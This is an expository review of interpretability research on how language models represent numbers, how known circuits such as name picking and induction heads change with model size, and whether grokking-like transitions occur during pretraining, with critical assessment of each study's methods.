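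Language models repeatedly show periods of 2, 5 and 10 because people write numbers in base 10. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of the base by training transformers from random weights on six-digit addition. The remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became perfectly separable in base 10, as did those modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. The researchers' explanation is that 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5 are products of numbers with no common factor, so a network can find the remainder for each factor separately and combine them, while 16 can't be split this way. This is reasonable, but they tested only three bases, and the explanation doesn't make clear why the network in base 16 failed to separate even numbers from odd ones.

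How a tokenizer splits numbers also affects how a model represents them. When operands had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split longer numbers into groups of three digits, so each group in the answer was the sum of two groups, plus a possible carry, modulo 1,000. This turned ordinary addition into a series of modular problems, and the networks learned separable classes with either optimiser. When sums went only up to 999, each number was a single token and no sum wrapped around. Addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111 would have given the same training examples, so the task imposed no modulus. In this case the networks had no separable classes, and their spectra varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

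One of these single-token runs grokked, and another with the same optimiser but a different seed never generalised. Much like in a classic grokking experiment, the network trained on about 500,000 different sums, roughly 1,000 times each. The same architecture showed no delay in generalising on nine-digit addition, and no phase change in its number representations when it was trained on text. At a fixed size of 300 million parameters, the delay therefore depended on the task and the training data. The run that grokked did not produce the circles found in the small networks.

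| | Small network, addition modulo 113 | Language models, ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Periods | 113/k, with k varying between runs | 2, 5 and 10, plus longer ones |
| What sets them | Random initial weights | Base 10 and the way text uses numbers |
| Size of the sum | Irrelevant, because sums wrap around | Needed, to tell 108 from 118 |
| Where the two numbers combine | One layer of attention and neurons | MLP layers 14 to 18 in GPT-J, mainly layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B |

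The algorithm in large language models differs from the modular circuit because it must also track the size of the sum. A circuit with only the short periods would confuse all numbers that share a last digit. The modular circuit has nothing like the long waves or Claude's estimating path. The part that handles remainders is much more similar, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has groups of neurons with a shared period that resemble those in the small networks.

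The calendar results show that the geometry of a model's representations can be misleading on its own. Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 to answer questions about months, even though it represents the months in a circle, as one would expect if it worked like a small network trained on addition modulo 12. It presumably uses base 10 because a general addition mechanism is useful for far more of its text than one specific to months. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could not give sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 when asked for them explicitly.

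## Whether known language circuits keep their form in larger models

The comparison for addition is between small networks trained on one task and language models trained on text, which differ in much more than size. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison, because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and each has 154 saved checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in six of them, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured only behaviour in the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because tracing circuits there would have taken too much compute.

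### Four tasks across the Pythia models

The tasks all come from earlier circuit research, and even small models can do them.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Name picking (indirect object identification) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, not John |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he, not she |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher |
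| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, not is |

Every model except the smallest ended training with about the same score on each task. Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, as the quantization model predicts. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On name picking, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the learning curves of the two largest models were more like that of the 160-million-parameter model.

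Patching every connection between components in every checkpoint would take far too long, so Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the loss. They then ranked the connections by these estimates and looked for the smallest set that met their 80% threshold.

### The name-picking circuit

For name picking, they also worked out what the heads do, and found that the Pythia models follow the same three steps Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small: detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the other one. In the first step, induction heads work alongside the duplicate-token heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the last step, copy-suppression heads assist the name movers by lowering the scores of words the model is about to repeat.

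Copy suppression hurts performance in GPT-2 small because it lowers the score of the right name. In the Pythia models, both names already have high scores before the copy suppression heads act, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often. That name is "John", the wrong answer, so suppressing it improves performance.

To check whether other models and checkpoints use the same algorithm, Tigges and colleagues tested each step of the algorithm separately. They divided the effect of corrupting the expected heads by the effect of corrupting all the heads that could influence the same point. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They stayed roughly level from the time the circuit formed until the end of training.

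The individual heads in the circuits changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. In the greater-than circuit of the same model, a head in layer 5 raised the score of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") until late in training, when a head in layer 11 began to do so more strongly. Performance barely changed in either case. Circuits in larger models kept more of their components from one checkpoint to the next.

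The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, has no duplicate-token heads in its name-picking circuit, while the larger ones do. It presumably relies on induction heads alone to detect the repeated name. Its algorithm has the same three steps as that of the larger models, but it has only one of their two ways to carry out the first step.

The ratios are good evidence that all these models have heads with the known roles, but weaker evidence that the rest of the computation matches. A head counted as a name mover if it passed a copying test on just over 10% of samples, and a head could count towards the first step if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average. These loose criteria make high ratios easier to reach. At a ratio of 50%, heads with no known role account for half of the effect. The study didn't examine how any of the circuits represent names geometrically.

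### Circuit size and model size

Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of heads and MLPs in each circuit over all checkpoints and correlated that average with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both name picking and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They attribute the increase to more heads doing the same job in larger models.

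With only six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlation for the greater-than task does. The name-picking correlation also appears to include the 70-million-parameter model, which never learned that task and had the smallest circuit. But all four correlations are positive, so the trend is probably real.

The study reports only that circuit size correlates with the number of parameters. The cause is less clear, because a larger model usually also has more components that a circuit could include. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads and 6 MLPs, while the one with 2.8 billion parameters has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, so a circuit that took up a constant share of the components would grow about twenty-fold between them. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters could help separate the two explanations, since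 it has only 128 heads, fewer than the 144 in the model with 160 million. If its circuits are small, circuit size follows the number of heads rather than the number of parameters.

Tigges and colleagues stress that small models can do the tasks they studied. Harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and circuits for those could change more with size. The largest Pythia model performs no better on the studied tasks than models a tenth of its size, so there is little reason to expect that it learned a better method. The results also come from a single model family with a shared architecture and training procedure.

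### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

Results from a second model family are similar, though they cover a narrower range of sizes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the name-picking analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The larger model ranked the right name above the wrong one in all 1,000 test sentences, and every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described was active.

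One of those types, the negative name mover, worked differently in GPT-2 medium. These heads lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, which hinders the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues suggested that they keep the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, a head of this type in layer 19 attends only to the second "John" and lowers its score, which supports the correct answer. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. Size may not be the reason for the change, because the copy-suppression heads in Pythia models already help at 160 million parameters.

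Merullo and colleagues then used GPT-2 medium to test whether the circuit serves other tasks. They described three coloured objects on a table and asked for the colour of one of them, a task GPT-2 small did too poorly to study. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the 32 most important for name picking. The main difference was in the middle step, where "content-gatherer" heads passed the mover heads information about which object the question concerned. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike.

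The researchers corrected this by forcing three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing any new errors. Part of this gain was almost guaranteed, because the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting it alone gave an accuracy of 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, which is more informative because these heads work mainly by steering the mover heads. The mover heads did turn away from the wrong colours, as expected from the name-picking circuit.

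Merullo and colleagues conjecture that larger models do better on such tasks by repeating a component that smaller models already have, without learning a new algorithm. In GPT-2 medium, the inhibition heads are in the middle layers, where the information about which object the question concerns may still be incomplete. A deeper model could have more inhibition heads in later layers, after that information is complete, which would make it more accurate. Nobody has tested this on a deeper model.

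### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same methods to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, which requires knowing the right answer and finding its letter.

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer text |
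|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has learned some of the answers but cannot convert them into letters, a task on which guessing scores 25%. On an artificial test that required no factual knowledge, only the largest model beat chance. The smaller models therefore lack this ability and have no circuit for it to compare with the largest model's.

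The standard methods worked at this size. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each one contributes directly to the score of the right letter, and found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. These components are only the last stage of the circuit, so their number can't be compared with the 26 heads of the complete circuit in GPT-2 small.

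Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Content-gatherer heads in earlier layers pass them information about which answer is right. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name "content-gatherer" for heads that play a similar role in GPT-2 medium. Heads that gather information about the target and heads that copy the chosen item therefore appear in models that differ 200-fold in size. However, the models were studied on different tasks, and the similarity is based on the researchers' own descriptions of the heads.

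Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to establish what these heads represent. To choose a label, a head compares a vector from the end of the prompt with a vector from each label. The researchers reduced these vectors to three dimensions without losing performance, and in a typical head the four labels lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. They suspected that each corner stood for a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the same three dimensions should work for other labels. With random capital letters instead of A to D, these dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, the model itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads hardly contributed. The heads seem to combine a general notion of list position with something specific to the letters A, B, C and D.

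It also remains unclear why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the change pass through the rest of the network. Later layers may compensate for the change, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Researchers can locate the important components of a very large model, but a description of what those components do that is accurate for one task may fail when the labels change.

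### The heads behind in-context learning

The clearest evidence that mechanisms change with size concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" can infer that it should supply the opposite. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of this ability. The evidence was strong for small models without MLPs, where the researchers could trace the computation, but mainly correlational for large ones.

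A second candidate is the function-vector head, which produces a compact vector that represents the task ("give the opposite" in the example). To identify these heads, researchers average a head's output over many correct prompts for a task, then insert that average when the model runs on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers. If the head's output represents the task, the right answer's score rises.

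Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled selected heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt. The two types are largely distinct, and in seven of the models no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But a head that scores high on one measure also tends to score fairly high on the other, so disabling one type partly disables the other. To avoid this, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when disabling induction heads, and vice versa.

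With this correction, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two types widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally.

The result is least certain for the smallest model, which has only 48 heads. Its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Sparing one head may not be enough to separate the two types, which would make their effects look more alike than they are.

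The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. The 2022 study used the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which reflects how much a model benefits from a longer context. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million, neither type mattered more than random heads. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore arises because they use "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

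Larger models kept their induction heads, and induction scores were similar across model sizes. Function-vector scores also showed no clear trend with size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually wide heads, and low in both the smallest Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, the degree to which the models' answers depended on each type of head did change with size. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms. Both mechanisms are present over most of the size range, so the change is more limited than a new algorithm, but someone who studied only the smallest model would misjudge which mechanism matters in a large one.

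In their training checkpoints, many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. The researchers suggest that induction helps the more complex function-vector mechanism develop, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

### Attention design as an alternative to size

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention affects its circuits more than the model's size does. In the Pythia models, every head has its own matrices for choosing what to attend to and what to copy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the matrices that produce keys (the vectors a head compares with its query to decide where to attend) and values (the vectors it copies). Sharing these matrices saves memory when the model runs, and most current large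 models use grouped-query attention or something similar.

Venkatesh disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to eliminate 80% of the performance on three tasks: name picking, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France.

| Model | Name picking | Repeated sequence | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
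| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The families differ greatly, and size has no consistent effect within either. This is compatible with the growth that Tigges and colleagues found. They counted the components that are sufficient for a task, while Venkatesh counted how many must be removed to break the circuit, and even a circuit of a hundred components can fail when it loses one.

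It is much less certain that attention design causes the contrast. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training procedure, and that only a comparison of matched models with and without grouped-query attention could identify the cause. The factual recall prompts also differed. Pythia was given plain sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 was given a question-and-answer format. Even within Pythia, the result depended on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the count for the largest model fell from 93 to 4.

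The counts also use different units. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer but only two shared sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six heads, or half of the layer's attention. Disabling one head in Pythia-1.4B affects a sixteenth of a layer's attention. Some of the concentration therefore results from disabling more heads at once.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both name picking and factual recall is in the first layer. A first-layer head could notice that a name occurs twice, but it can't also steer attention away from that name and copy the other one, because those steps must come later. The head may therefore be necessary for the task without being the whole circuit. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so disabling half of that layer's attention could damage almost anything the model does. Venkatesh used zero ablation, which can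 cause excess damage, so this is more likely. As a control, Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers and found no damage. This shows that the first layer is unusually important, but showing that it is important for facts or names in particular would require checking whether the damaged model can still do unrelated tasks.

The boldest claim is that factual recall undergoes a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where the circuit collapses into a single bottleneck. One sentence in the paper puts the number of removals needed to break the smallest Qwen2.5 model at eight, but the results table and another sentence in the same passage put it at one. If the correct number is one, the number of removals doesn't change with model size.

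The models still differ in the location of the most important head for facts, which is in layer 4 of the smallest model and in layer 0, the first, of the other two. The smallest model loses 36% of its accuracy when attention in the first layer is disabled, while the others lose 97% and 93%. (The paper attributes these figures to a single shared set in one passage and to the whole layer in another.) The difference is real, but there is no model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the data can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual.

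Two further results suggest problems with the tests. The Pythia models gave the right name only 1.3 to 1.7 times the probability of the wrong one (logit differences of 0.29 to 0.55), compared with about 35 times for GPT-2 small. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in that model's name-picking circuit. In Venkatesh's test, the model's loss on repeated sequences was far worse than guessing.

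### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Li and Subramani (2026) addressed the control missing from that study in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They asked whether the circuit for a task stays the same from one example to the next, and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They examined five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including name picking, addition and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

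With the gradient-based method that Tigges and colleagues used, circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of the same task. For the median model and task, 89% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly because they contained the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

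Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite properties. Disabling a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than disabling another task's neurons, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit.

Addition was an exception among the coarser circuits. Disabling the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks, which fits the evidence that language models have a dedicated mechanism for addition.

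Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second way of estimating components' importance and found that changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Comparisons between model sizes are therefore meaningful only if researchers use one method throughout, as Tigges and colleagues did.

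Their circuit sizes are still open to question. If a typical circuit is mostly MLPs that every task needs, circuits may be larger in deeper models simply because those models have more of these MLPs. The finding that the name-picking algorithm persists is less open to this doubt because it relies on tests of what individual heads do.

Li and Subramani raise a similar doubt about the 78% overlap between the name-picking and coloured-objects circuits, which might reflect a shared algorithm or just heads that any task needs. Merullo and colleagues have some evidence for a shared algorithm. They note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially nothing with the name-picking circuit, and the mover heads in GPT-2 medium responded to their intervention as the algorithm predicts.

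### Circuits in networks with few connections

A circuit's size also depends on how the network was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. On 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same loss. These circuits could perform the tasks on their own, and removing them severely reduced performance.

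One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

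When Gao and colleagues widened these models but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. In the Pythia models, by contrast, circuits grew with model size. The two results use different units, since Gao and colleagues counted individual connections and the Pythia study counted heads and MLPs. Still, the result suggests that larger circuits in dense models do not necessarily mean more complicated algorithms. The same steps may be spread over more components that also serve other purposes, as one would expect if features are in superposition.

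The small circuits also made some errors predictable. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. In a long list, many other tokens dilute the average, so the model should underestimate the nesting and leave out a bracket. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The dense models may therefore use a similar averaging step, though the shared error is only indirect evidence of this.

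A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense model Pythia-70M. But sparse training is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun to train sparse models whose internal vectors can be translated into those of an existing dense model. These results are preliminary, so the approach cannot yet be used to independently check circuits in models with billions of parameters.

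## Sudden changes during the training of language models

A language model's average loss falls smoothly over most of its training, so the loss curve rarely shows when a circuit forms. Induction heads are the best-known exception. They form early, within a short stretch of training, and improve predictions for so many tokens that they cause a bump in the loss curve.

### How induction heads form

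An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Suppose a text contains "Harold Finch" and later "Harold" again, and that each name is one token. The earlier head copies information about "Harold" into the running vector at "Finch". When "Harold" recurs, the induction head uses this information to attend to "Finch" and raises the score of "Finch" as the next token. The earlier head doesn't help with copying until an induction head can use its output, which may be one reason the ability appears abruptly.

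In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, including small networks of one to six layers and a series of six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token. In the larger series, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A drop of 0.15 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is 16% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th, and a drop of 0.4 means 49% higher.

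Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss also briefly fell faster, the only interruption in a steadily flattening curve. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases and worse at predicting text that departed from an earlier phrase. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, "Potter" became harder to predict after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

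The timing hardly depended on size, even though the largest model had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest in its series. However, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each larger model, with the number of training steps doubling from one snapshot to the next. Near the transition, most of these models had snapshots at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so the researchers could have missed differences in timing of nearly a factor of two. In the small networks, the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, but these networks also trained on an earlier version of the dataset, so size may not explain the difference.

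Context length may matter more than model size for when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. All of Olsson's models had the same context length, 8,192 tokens, so by this result their induction heads should form at similar times. Muşat and colleagues also proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the head. No one has yet extended the analysis to full language models.

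### From causal to correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues used two kinds of experiment to show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models. In one, they removed attention heads one at a time and measured how in-context learning changed. In networks without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small networks with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but this is weaker evidence that they account for most of it, because attention and MLPs may produce part of it together.

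The other experiment changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of the previous token into the key of the current one. This does the earlier head's job, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer networks normally never show the jump in in-context learning, but with this change they did, and two-layer networks showed it sooner.

The researchers had no ablations for the larger series and observed only that the heads and the ability appeared together. Both could have a common cause. For example, the models might learn at this point to chain heads across layers in general, which would produce other useful circuits at the same time. Larger models have more heads and therefore more room for such circuits. The in-context score stayed constant after the transition, but the mechanism behind it may have changed. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector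 heads start out as induction heads, which suggests that the mechanism does change.

Later ablations partly fill this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that larger models still need induction heads to continue patterns. The result does not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, whose models had to infer a task from examples.

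The mechanism can also vary for reasons unrelated to size. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different kind of induction head in GPT-2. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous "Harold" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. The models Olsson and colleagues trained can't do this because they don't store position in the running vector. Two models can therefore both have induction heads, and even acquire them at the same point in training, but use different algorithms.

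### Repeated text and damage to induction heads

Olsson's models were never trained on the same text twice, but real training datasets often contain duplicates. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text appeared once, and the rest came from a small subset that they repeated many times. They measured the harm from repetition by finding how much smaller a model trained without repetition could be and still have the same test loss.

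An 800-million-parameter model performed worst when 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the total, appeared 100 times and so made up 10% of training. The other 90% of the training text was not repeated. The model's test loss was about as high as that of a model half its size. (The paper's summary gives the equivalent size as 400 million parameters, and its results section gives it as 340 million.)

When repeated text made up a fixed 10% of the training data, an intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. Fewer repeats mean a larger repeated subset, which the model can't memorise, while more repeats mean a smaller one, which it can memorise using little of its capacity. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

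Hernandez and colleagues explain why memorising pays with a rough calculation. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half the size about 2.2. If the model memorises the repeated 10% perfectly but does as badly as the smaller model on the rest, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. Training rewards this exchange even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

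When 3% of the training data was text repeated the most harmful number of times, the models' ability to copy suffered far more than one would expect from the test loss.

| Measure | Equivalent reduction in model size |
|---|---|
| Test loss on ordinary text | At most 1.15-fold |
| How well heads attend to the token that induction would copy | 1.47-fold on average |
| Loss on a paragraph copied 11 times | Up to 3-fold |

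(One passage in the paper gives the middle figure as twofold.) The rough calculation above also fits the first row. If halving the model's size raises the loss by 0.2, a 1.15-fold reduction raises it by about 0.04, while memorising 3% of the text lowers it by 0.06.

These measurements connect the scaling laws to circuits. Such a model has the same loss as a slightly smaller one, but it copies no better than a model a third of its size. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in how well a particular circuit works. The causal link is less certain. Heads were disproportionately damaged only when the repeated share was small. When the researchers examined a two-layer network closely, they couldn't establish whether its induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it.

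The most harmful number of repeats also depends on model size. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times as large, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times as large. With 122 repeats, the repetition harmed models of around a billion parameters most. Extrapolating this trend suggests that even two repeats could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, though only if it trained on no more than 100 billion tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds a similar pattern when the whole dataset repeats. The gap between the actual loss and the Chinchilla formula's prediction for the same amount of fresh text grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and it grew more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

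### Claims of grokking in pretraining

In Hernandez's experiments, memorisation seems to displace a general circuit, the reverse of what happens in grokking. But when 90% of the tokens were repeats, the test loss of some models fell, rose and then fell again, so they improved on new text after a period of overfitting. Ordinary pretraining involves much less repetition, and researchers disagree about whether anything like grokking happens there.

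*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of copying in a 162-million-parameter model as a special form of grokking. But a late or sudden gain is grokking in the original sense only if the model had already fitted its training examples. Olsson's models learned to copy abruptly without having seen any text twice, so a model can suddenly get better at copying without first memorising its training examples.

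Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, made a broader claim about OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs (the experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and examined texts and benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Their comparison worked as follows:

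1. They counted a training text as memorised from the checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value.
2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly to follow instructions and tested it on the benchmarks.
3. They grouped the texts by when the model memorised them, and the questions by when its answers became consistently correct.
4. They paired groups of texts with groups of questions on similar subjects and compared the timing.

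In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose only after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorised later. They call this local grokking. They state that a single transition across the whole model "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

The evidence for local grokking is weak. OLMoE trained on most of its data about once, so a text's loss can be low enough to count as memorised before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the low loss to what the model learned from other texts. But predicting an unseen text well is a form of generalisation. The delay they report may therefore be between two kinds of generalisation, predicting text and answering questions about similar material, and the second could just be harder.

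The grouping also guarantees part of the result. If a group contains only questions that the model answers consistently from a certain checkpoint onwards, its accuracy has to be high from then on. The timing is still informative, since accuracy could rise before or after the loss on matching texts levels off, but four pairs are too few to show how often it rises before. Because the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, even a gradual change could look like a jump.

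Li and colleagues also recorded which experts handled each text in each layer and counted how many changes would turn one text's sequence of experts into another's. This distance kept falling after the loss had levelled off, so different texts increasingly shared the same experts. It fell most in the early layers and rose in the last layer. If sharing experts reflects shared computation, as the researchers believe, the model was changing internally in a way that could not be seen in the loss.

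The distance correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (−0.93 to −0.98), but over very few checkpoints. The reported rank correlations are typical of perfectly ordered series of four to six points with one tie. Any two quantities that change steadily during training would be highly correlated over so few points. The paper also measures how smoothly a text passes between experts in successive layers, but it is unclear whether higher values mean smoother or rougher transitions. The formula gives rougher transitions a higher value, yet the paper interprets the measure's positive correlation with accuracy as a sign of smoother ones. The paper also did not alter the routing to test whether it affects generalisation.

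### A test with unseen phrases

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues had no validation set and that fine-tuning might have affected the results. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters from scratch for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. They tested the models directly on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

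For each pair, they identified the phrase containing the grammatical contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They put the pair in the exposed group if either version appeared word for word in the training text, and in the unexposed group otherwise. They then measured how much later the unexposed group reached 80% accuracy. For five types of grammatical contrast, the lag in the 60-million-parameter models was usually 100 to 900 steps. A sixth type showed no lag.

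Random groups of the same sizes rarely had such large lags, so group size doesn't explain the result. But phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't. The random groups don't control for this, so the lag may exist only because models learn grammar for common words first. The researchers also counted a phrase as exposed if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model reached 80% before seeing it. Splitting the examples separately at each checkpoint and matching the groups for word frequency would address both problems.

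The result also rests on only six of the 67 types of contrast in the benchmark. The models learned 19 types too early to measure a delay and never reached 80% on 27 others, and further requirements excluded 15 more. The two other model sizes generally showed the same order, though the length of the delay varied.

| | Original grokking experiments | Li and colleagues | Muckatira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
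| Training examples | The same equations many times | Most texts about once | Web text, with some test phrases in it |
| Sign that the model has fitted them | Near-perfect training accuracy | Low and stable loss | 80% accuracy on exposed phrases |
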